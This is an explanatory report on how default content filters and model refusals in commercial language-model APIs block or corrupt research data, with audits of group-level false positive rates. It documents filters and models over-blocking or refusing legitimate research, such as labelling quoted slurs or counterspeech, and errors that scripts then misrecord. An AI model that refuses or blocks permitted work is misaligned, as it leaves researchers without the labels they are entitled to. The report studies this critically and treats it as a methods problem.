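# How default content filters in commercial language-model APIs affect research datasets and reproducibility

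## What a provider-side filter is and where it enters a research project

A provider-side filter is a classifier that the seller of a language model runs separately from the model. It can block a request before the model receives it or withhold the model's answer. Providers install these filters to keep hateful, sexual, violent or dangerous text out of the products their customers build. When a political scientist sends ten thousand social-media posts to a commercial model for labelling, each post goes through the same kind of check as a message to a shopping assistant, and some posts may come back without a label.

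The researcher reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another over the internet. A short script, often in Python or R, puts each text into a prompt (the instructions plus the material), sends it and stores the response. The response is a structured message that contains the model's text and other fields, including a status code that shows whether the request went through and a field that gives the reason the model stopped writing. The script extracts only the fields its author chose, and because few researchers read through ten thousand responses, they usually don't see the rest.

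The most straightforward research use is labelling existing text. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) describes the process in the social sciences and humanities. The researcher turns a codebook, the written rules that human coders would follow, into instructions for the model, sends them with each text, and compares a sample of the model's labels with human labels. Researchers are drawn to this method because manual labelling at scale is slow, expensive and often inconsistent. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 computational social science papers on using models to label text and found only eight that argue against it.

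Other projects have a model write or rewrite the data. Kolla and colleagues tested automated moderation on 144 rule-breaking posts, 61 of them written by GPT-3.5, according to *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Some projects study the model itself. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, Potash (2026) had six models play 408 games in which a model must identify a hidden Wikipedia paragraph by asking yes-or-no questions.

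A filter harms each kind of study differently. A labelling study loses a measurement of a text that still exists, whereas in a generation study the researchers never receive the text. In an evaluation, the filter's effects, good or bad, may be attributed to the model.

### Filters, refusals and their neighbours

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filter on Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. Classifiers check the prompt and then the completion, which is the model's answer. They sort text into four harm categories (hate, sexual, violence, self-harm) and grade its severity as safe, low, medium or high. Blocking starts at a threshold of estimated severity. Other providers set the threshold on the estimated probability of harm. Microsoft's June 2026 documentation calls this arrangement a guardrail. A guardrail on a model can either only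 annotate risky text or also block it, which means stopping the request or withholding the output.

In a model refusal, unlike a filter block, the model receives the prompt and, because of its training, declines the task, usually with a sentence such as "I can't help with that." Providers' terminology makes the two easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* separates three cases. When a classifier intervenes, the API marks the response with the stop reason "refusal". When a request fails the API's input checks, the API returns an error. When the model itself declines, the reply arrives as ordinary text, without that stop reason. As of November 2026, then, "refusal" in Anthropic's API means that a classifier blocked the response. Research papers also mix the two. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) counts both error codes and written replies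 as refusals, and finds the written ones by searching for a list of stock phrases.

The difference matters because a block reflects the hosting company's filter rather than the model's behavior. For example, *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) used Azure to send OpenAI's o4-mini the question "How do I hunt down a human?" from the safety benchmark SORRY-Bench. Azure's filter returned an error before the question reached the model. The study scored the item as a refusal, but it also set a separate field to record that the provider's filter had made the decision. Without that field, a reader would think o4-mini itself had refused.

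A moderation endpoint is a separate service that scores text for harm and returns the scores without generating anything. OpenAI runs one and tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy rather than as an automatic decision to block.

Training-data filtering happens earlier still, when a developer removes harmful documents from the text it will use to train a model. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports, tested seven such filters, and found that the filters also worsen the underrepresentation of groups vulnerable to discrimination.

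### One record, from prompt to spreadsheet

In an invented post, a woman describes a bus journey on which a stranger used a slur against her brother, who has Down's syndrome, and she quotes the word. A researcher wants to know whether the post expresses hatred of a protected group, meaning people who share a characteristic that discrimination law or policy covers, such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation. The right label is no, because the woman is reporting abuse.

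The script joins the post to the instructions, and the filter scores the resulting prompt. Some researchers pack many texts into one request to save money or because the task demands it, and then a post can be lost because of another text in the same request. Potash had this problem with prompts that held 1,024 encyclopedia paragraphs. A single unacceptable paragraph made the whole prompt of about 126,000 tokens (word pieces) unusable, and the error message didn't identify the paragraph. To find it, he had to repeatedly split the set in half and resubmit.

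Suppose we send our post in a request of its own. If Azure's classifiers place the prompt at a filtered severity, the API returns an error and the model never receives the post. The record is lost, but the researcher can see the loss if the script logs errors. On some of Anthropic's models, the researcher can switch on a fallback model, which answers when a filter has stopped the first model. The spreadsheet then has a label for the post, but a different model produced it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the response includes the name of the model that answered, but a script that stores only the text discards that name.

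If the prompt passes the filter, the reply may still be a model refusal. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) acknowledges that models which learn to decline harmful material in otherwise harmless tasks could also reject a plain explanation of a discriminatory term. The refusal looks like any other reply, so what gets recorded depends on how the script parses it. A script that accepts only "yes" or "no" as an answer records a blank. One that searches for the letters "no" will find them inside "cannot" and save a label that the model never gave.

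The filter then checks the model's output. A bare "no" gives it almost nothing to act on, but researchers often ask for a reason as well, and a reason for this label is likely to repeat the slur. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) asked for a reason from systems that could write one. When Azure's filter catches an ordinary completion, the API returns no content and gives "content_filter" as the reason for stopping, but the status code still indicates success. In rare cases the API returns part of a longer response, and if the researcher has chosen to stream the answer, the pieces already sent are not withdrawn. A reply that breaks off after "The post contains a hateful slur" reads very much like a yes. If the filter is down or too slow, Azure lets the answer through unchecked and records an error in a separate field, so two identical posts can be treated differently on the same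 afternoon.

In the last step, the script saves a result, and the researcher's own rule for handling blocks can change the record even when the provider has reported the block correctly. Chou and colleagues asked seven models whether posts from the social network Bluesky were rude, intolerant or threatening. When a provider's filter flagged a post, they saved the answer as "yes", reasoning that the filter and the labelling task were meant to detect the same thing. That rule is defensible for a post full of threats, but in the intolerance test it would wrongly record the example of the woman on the bus as intolerant.

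A research script sometimes fails to detect a block. Anthropic's batch service, which processes large sets of requests together, marks a blocked item as "succeeded", and only the stop reason shows that it was blocked. The names of stop reasons also differ between tools. Inspect, the evaluation software of UK AISI (Britain's AI Security Institute), reports a final "refusal" from Anthropic's classifiers as "content_filter".

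A mismatch of this sort distorted results in Potash's study, although a length limit, not a filter, caused the problem. His script checked for one provider's spelling of the code for a cut-off reply, but Google's API used capitals. The script therefore accepted fragments of unfinished reasoning as moves in 96 calls across 33 of Gemini's 68 games, and Gemini appeared to lose all eight games at the largest size. After Potash fixed the check and reran the games at a lower reasoning setting, Gemini won six of the eight. Codes for blocks appear in the same field as codes for length, so a script can miss them in the same way.

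### Why research on hate and discrimination is exposed

Research on discrimination triggers content filters early because its raw material resembles what the filters are designed to stop, whereas a study of restaurant reviews could run for years without triggering one. Microsoft's hate category covers content that attacks a person or identity group, or uses discriminatory language about them, with reference to race, nationality, gender identity, sexual orientation, religion, disability and other attributes. Nearly the same definition could describe the contents of a hate-speech corpus. The listed attributes differ slightly between providers. Microsoft includes personal appearance and body size, while OpenAI's moderation endpoint includes caste and classifies hatred of unprotected groups, such as chess players, as harassment.

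Some posts in such a corpus are real abuse, and a filter that blocks them is doing what its provider promised. Others only talk about abuse, and blocking them when they do not break the stated policy is over-blocking, a false positive. Anigboro, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, call the wrongful flagging of acceptable text "speech suppression" and measure it for a given group as the group's false positive rate divided by the overall rate. A critic of the filter will care mostly about over-blocking, but the researcher loses a record either way, and a correct block can bias a result as badly as a mistaken one.

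Mistaking a quoted slur for an abusive one is a common filtering error. Philosophers and linguists distinguish using a word from mentioning it, and *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) argues that automated systems that miss this distinction silence people who object to hate. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) describes typical cases, in which a person repeats a slur to tell someone not to use it or quotes a hateful comment to rebut it point by point. Such quotation seems to have been rare in that study's data, though. When the researchers removed quoted passages from replies that opposed hate, replaced common slurs with the word "person", and measured toxicity again, the overall picture did not change. Quotation will be much more common in a dataset built around slurs.

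Reclaimed slurs are harder still, because a writer may use the word without hostility. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) had members of the affected communities label posts containing any of three such words, and notes that the essential context is often whether the writer belongs to the group. A filter that gets only the text of a post may have no way to know this. Chance and Chang ran four moderation systems and four general-purpose models on the resulting 300 posts, and none reliably agreed with the community's judgment. This is evidence that the judgment is difficult, but they did not test the filters on commercial generation APIs, so their result can't be used to estimate how often a given provider blocks. Fang and colleagues cite hate-speech detection as a task on which human annotators, too, will inevitably disagree. When they do, there is no settled answer to whether a particular block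 was over-blocking.

### There is no single default filter

Most researchers presumably leave the filter at its default settings, which apply when the user changes nothing and vary by provider, product and date. Chou and colleagues sent the same sets of posts, collected in August 2025, to several services. Azure's filter flagged between 130 and 324 posts per test, depending on the model and on whether the test concerned rudeness, intolerance or threats. Google's flagged one post in the rudeness test and none in the other two. This difference is consistent with the defaults the companies publish. Microsoft says its default for text models blocks content at medium severity and above. According to Google's *Safety settings*, as of October 2026, the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, though a few protections, such as those for child safety, are always on.

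Default filters differ in the subjects they block as well as in strictness. Potash's corpus was a random sample of Wikipedia, and two of his six providers, both of which host their models in China, rejected parts of it in 2026. Moonshot's filter blocked three of 1,024 paragraphs: one on a class of Taiwanese frigates, one on a Chinese intellectual whom the state purged as a rightist, and one on a Hong Kong activist. Z.ai's filter also blocked the paragraph on the activist, but that paragraph mentions a prostitution charge as well, and Potash could not tell which of the two triggered the filter. Among American providers, most of the block categories that Anthropic names cover subjects such as cyberattacks and biology, with a catch-all for other harms. OpenAI, on its own API in November 2026, may cut off individual end users of a customer's application over risky or suspicious activity in biology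 or chemistry. Azure sells OpenAI's models behind Microsoft's hate filter, so two researchers who report using the same OpenAI model may have sent their posts through quite different checks.

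## How the default filters decide and what they return

A default filter scores a text and compares the score with a threshold. Providers differ in what they score and how much they publish about it. Microsoft publishes long tables of definitions with sample sentences, while Anthropic lists five category names with a line or two on each. Researchers can learn a fair amount from Microsoft's tables about whether a corpus will pass the filter, but very little from Anthropic's list.

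### Microsoft grades severity

The filter on Azure OpenAI gives each text four grades, one per harm category, and one bad grade is enough to block it. If we number the levels safe = 0, low = 1, medium = 2 and high = 3, the default rule is:

block if max(hate, sexual, violence, self-harm) ≥ 2

As of June 2026, Microsoft applies this rule to both prompts and completions. Only the highest grade counts, so a text with a mild grade for hate can still be blocked for a high grade for violence.

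Historians have the most reason to worry about the default filter. Microsoft's description of medium violence includes "historical references to genocide and the Holocaust without endorsement or glorification", along with neutral references to known mass shootings and to terrorist groups. Taken literally, this means the default blocks a survivor's testimony or a museum caption. But Microsoft also grades as safe any text that merely contains violence-related terms in the context of history, education or the media. A sentence from a school textbook fits both descriptions, and Microsoft gives no rule for choosing between them. The classifier is also a trained model that doesn't apply the definitions line by line, so a sentence can get a grade that its description would not predict. Researchers can only find out how the filter grades their texts by sending it a sample.

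Microsoft is more lenient about quotation. Its default filter lets low-severity text through, and its low grade for hate includes slurs "in research papers, dictionaries, or media with a direct quote". That grade also covers text that praises or defends an identity group, and general outbursts such as "I hate you! You are so stupid." The medium grade includes insults to a group, claims that it is inferior, and denial of the Holocaust or slavery. Microsoft's example for this grade is the claim that nobody should hire old people, who belong in nursing homes. The high grade covers calls to violence, recruitment to extremist causes, and the glorification of Nazi symbols outside historical, educational or artistic settings.

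The post about the bus journey falls between these descriptions. The woman quotes a slur, but she is not writing a research paper, a dictionary or a news report, so the low grade fits her post only by analogy. If the classifier treats the slur as an insult to disabled people, it grades the post medium and the model never receives it.

The other categories can also affect research in neighbouring fields. Under sexual content, Microsoft rates prostitution and escort work as careers at medium severity, even without sex scenes, which could cause problems for a study of working conditions in the sex trade. The self-harm category lists "personal experiences" at both low and medium, so an interview study on depression could lose some participants' answers and keep others, with little in the definitions to explain why. Under violence, Microsoft rates content that refers to forced labour, domestic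 servitude, stalking or forced medical procedures as high. A project on the forced sterilisation of disabled women would therefore involve material rated high, which ordinary customers cannot set the filter to allow.

Microsoft trained and tested the four classifiers on text in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. They can work in many other languages, but Microsoft warns that the quality may vary and tells customers to run their own tests. The severity tables are therefore less reliable for a corpus in Arabic, Hindi or Polish.

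The layout of the prompt also affects what gets filtered. A chat request is a list of messages with roles: a system message for standing instructions, then user messages and the model's earlier answers. Microsoft checks the latest user message for the four harms, so a codebook that lists slurs as examples should not trigger the filter if it is in the system message. If the script instead pastes the codebook above each post in the user message, the filter checks the codebook too and could block every record in the dataset, including the harmless ones.

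Azure's defaults also include a few detectors without a severity scale. One detects jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules, and others stop completions that reproduce known text or code. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, any customer could switch these off in December 2025. A researcher who studies jailbreak attempts, or whose dataset includes posts with instructions for a chatbot, would want to do so.

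### Google estimates probability, and mostly leaves the filter off

As of October 2026, Google rates the probability that a text sent through the Gemini API is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, without considering how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may be rated more likely to be unsafe than "The robot slashed me up," even though the slashing is the worse injury. A hate-speech filter set to block only at high probability should therefore catch unmistakably hateful text but might miss a vicious post written in code words.

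This filter is off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, so few researchers will encounter it by accident. Customers can turn it on separately for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks. They can't turn off the built-in protections against what Google calls core harms.

Google also sells Gemini through a cloud service for organisations, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, where the rules differ slightly. Google's undated page *Safety and content filters* describes two scores for each category, one for probability and one for severity, each ranging from 0.0 to 1.0 and grouped into four levels. Under the default method, the filter blocks when either score reaches the threshold. An alternative method uses probability alone. If a researcher chooses to block only at high, the default method blocks a post with low probability and high severity,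 but the alternative lets it through. The service's web console, where researchers can test prompts before writing code, uses only probability. With the filter on, a pilot in the console could therefore pass posts that the filter later blocks when the researcher runs a script.

The cloud filter is also off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onward. However, the notes to a sample request on the same page still list "medium and above" as the default, which is apparently left over from an older version. A researcher who copies that line into a methods section will describe a filter that was not running.

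Some of the cloud service's fixed filters could affect ordinary research. One blocks sensitive personal information in the output, so a study that has Gemini rewrite complaints containing names and addresses may lose records even when every adjustable filter is off. Another stops the model when it seems to be reciting existing text.

### Anthropic and OpenAI look for particular hazards

Anthropic's documentation does not describe a severity scale or a threshold that customers can adjust. As of November 2026, Anthropic runs safety classifiers on its recent Claude models, including Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and sorts most blocks into five categories. The "cyber" and "bio" categories cover help with hacking and with biological harm. The "frontier_llm" category covers requests that could help someone develop a competing AI model, and "reasoning_extraction" covers requests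 for the model to write out its internal reasoning. The "general_harms" category covers everything else in the usage policy. A few blocks have no category, and Anthropic describes the empty value as permanent.

A blocked post from a hate-speech corpus would presumably be labeled "general_harms", a category that Anthropic says benign work can also trigger. Anthropic charges for blocks that arrive before any output in three other categories ("bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction"), saying that it had measured few false positives in them as of September 2026. It does not charge for such blocks in "general_harms". Anthropic publishes no error rate on that page, but the difference in billing suggests that it is less sure of its classifier in this category, where most research on discrimination would fall.

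The "reasoning_extraction" category can block a labelling study because of its prompt, regardless of what the posts contain. Many annotation prompts tell the model to think step by step and to return its reasoning in one field and its label in another. Anthropic says common causes of these blocks include a reasoning field in structured output and scratchpad sections that the model fills in before it answers. Prompts can still ask for a short explanation of the label or the evidence behind it. The researcher may only need to reword one line of the prompt, but would have to check the category to know that.

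OpenAI's API checks apply partly at the account level. As of November 2026, OpenAI classifies requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high-risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually beyond seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI documents this process for GPT-5, but the sample code on the same page calls a GPT-6.1 model, so the checks evidently apply to newer models too.

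A company that builds a product can attach a "safety identifier" to each end user, so that OpenAI can cut off one person instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI says it can't currently lift a block on an individual identifier. A research script usually has no end users. If it sends every post under one identifier, or under none, a cut-off would end data collection, and colleagues who share the account could also lose access.

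The blocks on identifiers currently apply only to biology and chemistry, and separate OpenAI safeguards cover cybersecurity. Neither targets hateful language. Researchers can request hate scores from OpenAI along with the model's answer, and OpenAI says the model "still generates normally" when they do. A hate-speech study should therefore meet fewer blocks on OpenAI's own API than behind Microsoft's filter, though researchers can't tell how many fewer from the documentation alone.

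### What the script receives

Some providers report a block with status code 200, which means that the request succeeded, others use 400, which means that the server rejected the request as faulty, and Azure uses both.

| Service | What comes back after a block | What careless code may save |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI, blocked prompt (June 2026) | HTTP 400, error code "content_filter" | A blank |
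| Azure OpenAI, blocked output (June 2026) | HTTP 200, finish reason "content_filter", usually no text | A blank or a parsing failure; occasionally a fragment |
| Gemini API, prompt or output (October 2026) | HTTP 400, usually with the error code "safety" | A blank |
| Gemini on Google's cloud platform, blocked output (undated) | A response with the finish reason "SAFETY" and its text removed | The word "None" |
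| Claude API (November 2026) | HTTP 200, stop reason "refusal", usually with an empty content list | A parsing failure or a blank |
| OpenAI API (2025–26) | An error with a code such as "invalid_prompt" or "cyber_policy" | A blank, logged as a faulty request |

Blanks come mostly from error handling. A script that sends ten thousand posts will hit timeouts and overloaded servers, so its author has it catch any error, leave the cell empty and move on. A block that arrives as an error then leaves the same empty cell as a dropped connection. The wording of the errors adds to the confusion. In August 2025, a user in the forum thread *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?* reported an OpenAI error of the type "invalid_request_error", which sounds like a bug in the script. Only the message text mentioned the usage policy. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* reports an Azure message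 that began "The response was filtered", although the filter had stopped the prompt and there was no response.

Many scripts also retry after an error. This helps when a server is overloaded, but Anthropic warns that resending a blocked request to the same model usually produces another block. On OpenAI's API, a retry loop might do harm, because repeated high-risk requests lead to the warning email and the loss of access.

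A parsing failure happens when a blocked request returns a successful reply with nothing to parse. Anthropic's sample response has the status 200, an empty list where the text should be, and zero output tokens. A Python script that reads the first item of an empty list crashes or logs an "index out of range" error. If the script joins whatever text it finds and passes the result to a parser that expects structured data, the parser raises an error about an empty string. In either log, the block looks like a model's failure to follow the output format, and a researcher could easily report it that way. Monitoring that only counts failed requests misses these blocks, so Anthropic advises customers to log them as a separate signal.

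Short answers are the most dangerous of these entries because they can be mistaken for real data. On Google's cloud platform, the text of a blocked response is Python's empty value, which becomes the word "None" when converted to text. If a codebook asks which protected group a post attacks and offers "none" as an answer, a script that converts replies to lowercase text will record the blocked post as attacking nobody. A fragment of an interrupted answer can cause a similar error. Anthropic tells customers to discard any partial output that precedes a block.

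Azure's newer Responses API, a different format for the same models, can report filtering through a status and a reason field. Muru S (2026), in *Responses API with MCP Tool attached to o3-deep-research is failed*, reported a long research task that ended with the status "incomplete" and the content filter as the reason. The status alone does not prove a block. In August 2025 Yoshioka (2025) described replies on Azure that had the same status even though the filters were already switched off. They consisted of one sentence, "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." A moderator on Microsoft's support site thought a model refusal was the likely cause, but judged this from the symptoms and did not test it. A script therefore needs to save the reason field along with the text and status, because the text may contain only an apology and the status is "incomplete" for both a block and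 a probable refusal.

The signals also differ in how precisely they identify what triggered the filter. Azure has separate signals for prompts and outputs, so a researcher can tell whether the post or the model's answer set off the filter. The Gemini API uses the code "safety" for both. It has separate codes for three kinds of blocked input (jailbreaks, prohibited content and blocklisted terms), and the messages for those begin with "Input blocked". For its recent models, Anthropic gives the category and a written explanation, but warns that the wording can change, so a script should not search it for keywords.

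With annotations on, Azure returns a severity grade for each of the four categories and a true-or-false value for whether the filter acted, even for text that passed. A researcher who stores these grades can see how many of the posts that passed were graded low severity, just under the threshold. On Google's cloud platform, the default "off" setting returns no scores. The BLOCK_NONE setting returns scores without blocking anything, but Google restricts who may use it.

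A detailed log also helps researchers report the problem when a provider blocks content that looks harmless. As of July 2026, OpenAI asked users who reported repeated mistakes to send the exact safety message, the model, the date, time and time zone, and the request ID. Researchers who record blocked responses only as blank cells in a spreadsheet won't have these details.

### Who may change the settings

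On the Gemini API, any customer can raise or lower the thresholds of the adjustable filters, which are off by default, so most researchers don't need to request a change. Microsoft's rules are stricter and harder to follow. Every Azure customer can change the level at which the four harm filters block, but turning them off or having them annotate without blocking required Microsoft's approval in December 2025. The default configuration, Microsoft.DefaultV2, can't be edited, so researchers who want different settings have to create a new configuration and assign it to the model. They can also override the model's configuration for a single request by specifying another in the request header. This is useful for comparing thresholds, but it means that two rows of one dataset can pass through different filters.

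In June 2026 Microsoft's guide had the filter labels the wrong way round, which could mislead anyone trying to loosen the filter. It labelled the Low setting, which flags content "at low severity and above", as "Least restrictive", although that setting blocks the most text. It labelled High, which flags only the most severe content, as "Most restrictive". Microsoft made the same mistake in the troubleshooting advice on that page, where it suggests "High blocking" as a cause of unexpected blocks, and in the setup guide, where it tells customers to start restrictive by choosing higher severity thresholds and then adjust downward. In December 2025 it had correctly described filtering low, medium and high content as the strictest configuration. A researcher who studies slurs and picks Low because it is labelled least restrictive would lose the quoted slurs that the default lets through.

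Even the most lenient filter setting open to all customers may block prompts that a customer considers harmless. Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, described a startup that had set its filters to block only high-risk content. In April 2026 Azure blocked one of the startup's prompts and, according to Bell, kept blocking it after the team had removed everything that could be misconstrued. The post gives only the customer's side and does not include the prompt, so readers cannot judge whether the block was a mistake. Bell applied on the startup's behalf to have the filters modified, but Microsoft refused, giving the reason as "Unmanaged".

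Managed customers have their own Microsoft account team and tend to be large organisations. In December 2025 Microsoft let only managed customers apply to switch the filters off, and added that "it is not possible to become a managed customer" at that time. Bell quoted a similar refusal in early May 2026, so the restriction still applied then. By June Microsoft described the eligible group as customers and partners with an account team "or under an eligible program". This adds a second route, at least on paper, but the wording doesn't make clear whether a university research project could use it. According to the how-to guide from the same month, ordinary customers can still override the hate, violence, sexual and self-harm controls but not delete them.

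Whether a university researcher's requests go through the default filters may depend on what the IT department has arranged. Washington University in St. Louis gives its staff access to models on Azure that run with the default filters, according to WashU's *Secure API access to AI endpoints* as of April 2026. One of them is Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, so Microsoft's filter also applies to a model that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI made. The university approves the service for data covered by American privacy laws on health and student records, so a researcher with confidential interviews has a good reason to use it and will get the default filter by doing so. But the university also hosts unfiltered models, and researchers whose work suffers can email the help desk to ask for an exception. Its list of frequently asked questions includes what to do when the filter prevents a research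 project, which suggests that this has happened.

Anthropic offers a fallback model rather than an exemption from its filters. OpenAI runs an access programme for beneficial work in the life sciences, but the page describing it mentions no comparable programme for the social sciences.

### Why providers filter by default, and who gets an exemption

Providers design the default filters for companies that build products, and they can't see those products' users. In Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users*, Sarah Bird, who works on responsible AI at the company, says the technology was essential to releasing chat features responsibly in products such as Bing. She presents adjustable filters as an advantage because a gaming platform and a classroom need different standards for violent language. OpenAI expects some people to try to use its customers' applications for things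 its policies forbid, and it added the checks with GPT-5 to keep hazardous information from those people.

Google, by contrast, leaves the additional filters off by default because of what it calls the model's "inherent safety", meaning that it relies on the model's training. The model may still refuse some posts that a filter would have blocked, so researchers aren't guaranteed an answer for every post.

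Anthropic sets safeguards for each model according to the model's capabilities. Some safeguards serve purposes other than safety. The "frontier_llm" category, for example, enforces a commercial term against helping to build competing models, and Anthropic admits that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it.

Providers have a reasonable argument for restricting who can turn the filters off. They receive a piece of text and an account number, and anyone who wants abusive material can claim to be a researcher. The argument is stronger for generation than for labelling. When a model labels a hateful post, the post already exists and the output may be a single word, so it is hard to see whom the block protects. DeCarlo (2025) made this complaint on Microsoft's support forum in April 2025, in *Disable Azure OpenAI content filter*. DeCarlo was using GPT-4o on Azure to find sensitive passages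 so that people could handle them properly, but the filter kept rejecting those passages. However, Azure's harm classifiers grade the text, and a post submitted for labelling can look much like one submitted as an example to imitate.

Researchers have objected to the lack of exemptions for some time. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) examined the written rules that the filters help to enforce. It cites an earlier finding that none of seven major developers with such rules gave researchers a comprehensive exemption, and it reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter against disproportionate enforcement. It gives the example of a ban on sexual content that would also stop a project to reduce the harms of sex work. Under these policies, prohibited content remains prohibited even when a particular use is likely to be beneficial.

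Where exemptions exist, users dispute who can get them. In the OpenAI forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, from August and September 2026, life scientists complained that the company's biology safeguards blocked routine work and that its exemption programme favoured people with institutional accounts. The user who started the thread, who works in genomics and teaching, argued that such rules add another barrier for scientists in Brazil and other countries where laboratories already have fewer resources. A virologist in Taiwan, whose university had no OpenAI account through which to apply, had asked whether the acidity inside infected cells changes as a virus replicates and got a warning instead of an answer. A doctoral student in the United States suggested that OpenAI instead verify individuals using identity documents, transcripts and publications.

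People post in such a thread because something went wrong, so their posts can't show how often it happens. They were also writing mostly about ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and about biology. But Microsoft's exemption from the hate filter has also depended on the type of account. A sociologist at Washington University can ask the help desk for an unfiltered model. A sociologist with an ordinary paid Azure account can raise the threshold to high, but the filter will still block the most hateful posts in the corpus.

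## Which groups' text the filters block more often

Providers publish little about how their classifiers perform on text about particular groups, so most of the evidence comes from outside researchers. They have mainly tested moderation endpoints and similar classifiers, which flag text rather than block it. Their audits show that a neutral word such as "gay" or "Muslim" can raise an acceptable sentence's score towards the threshold for flagging. Their findings are less consistent on how often this happens and which groups it affects most.

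### Two error rates for each group

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of rule-breaking texts that it passes. To compare groups, auditors calculate both rates separately for texts about each group.

Suppose human coders label 1,000 posts about Muslims and 1,000 about Christians as hateful or not hateful, and a researcher then sends all the posts to a filter.

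| | Posts about Muslims | Posts about Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable posts | 600 | 900 |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 90 | 45 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 5% |
| Hateful posts | 400 | 100 |
| Hateful posts missed | 80 | 40 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 40% |
| All posts flagged | 410 | 105 |

The filter's overall false positive rate is 9% (135 of 1,500 acceptable posts). Dividing each group's rate by the overall rate, as Anigboro and colleagues do, gives about 1.7 for posts about Muslims and 0.6 for posts about Christians. The filter also misses hate against Christians twice as often.

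The last row is a poor guide to bias, although researchers notice it first. Posts about Muslims are almost four times as likely to be blocked as posts about Christians, partly because more of them are hateful. If the filter had the same two error rates (9% and 24%) for both groups, it would still flag 358 posts about Muslims and 157 about Christians. Without labels for each post, researchers cannot tell whether the filter's error rates differ between the groups.

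The audits sort texts mostly by the group they mention or portray, not by who wrote them. "Text about disabled people" therefore includes posts by their relatives and by people who despise them, but excludes posts by disabled people on other subjects, such as football.

### Acceptable text that the services flag

In 2024 Anigboro and colleagues sent more than 570,000 texts to five systems: OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Google's Moderate Text service, Perspective (a comment-scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw), Meta's open-weight classifier Llama Guard 2, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a general model that they gave a short prompt to answer ALLOW or BLOCK. About 544,000 texts were short, mostly online comments and tweets. The other 31,000 were longer and closer to what people ask generative models to write. Most of these were plot summaries of films and television episodes, which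 the team labelled using age ratings. If a film was suitable for 13-year-olds, its plot summary counted as acceptable, and any flag was a false positive.

Three of the systems return a yes-or-no flag. Their overall false positive rates were 19% for OpenAI, 20% for Llama Guard and 30% for Claude. The table compares each group's rate on the short texts with the system's overall rate on those texts.

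| Text about | OpenAI | Llama Guard | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Christian religions | 2.19 | 2.05 | 1.80 |
| White people | 2.04 | 2.33 | 1.97 |
| Women | 1.62 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| Men | 1.55 | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| Non-white people | 1.35 | 2.27 | 1.25 |
| LGBT people | 1.35 | 1.42 | 0.92 |
| Christians | 1.23 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Straight people | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.65 |
| Disabled people | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

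Most groups can have a ratio above 1 because the overall rate includes many texts that mention no group. Texts that mention non-Christian religions or white people have high ratios on all three systems, so the high ratios aren't limited to minorities. Comments that mention white people are probably often arguments about race, and some will also have mentioned Black people, since one comment could carry several tags.

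For the longer texts, OpenAI's ratio for disability rose from 0.72 to 3.31, and its ratio for men reached 6.44. These figures are based on far fewer false positives, 43 and 97. The ratios for single datasets are meaningless. The most extreme, 53.57 for men in short television summaries, comes from three false positives.

For the systems that return scores, the team compared each group's median score on acceptable text with the overall median. Perspective's worst result on the short texts was for LGBT people, at 1.58 times the overall median. Google's worst result on the longer texts was for non-Christian religions, at 3.5 times. The team took each text's highest score across all of Google's categories, including "religion and belief", where a film about a rabbi should score highly. I would therefore discount Google's figure if it weren't for the other audits.

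*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reported a more extreme result for the same Google service. The team, led by Hartmann's group at the Technical University of Berlin, sent more than five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. They used four English datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and acceptable texts. Two of the datasets show how much the error rates depend on the material. Civil Comments contains fairly long online comments with open abuse, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied insults.

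| Service | Civil Comments: false positives | Civil Comments: false negatives | SBIC: false positives | SBIC: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Google text moderation | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |

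Perspective's good result on Civil Comments may overstate how well it works, because Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, also published that dataset. On a third dataset, HateXplain, which consists of short posts, each of the five services flagged more than 40% of the acceptable texts.

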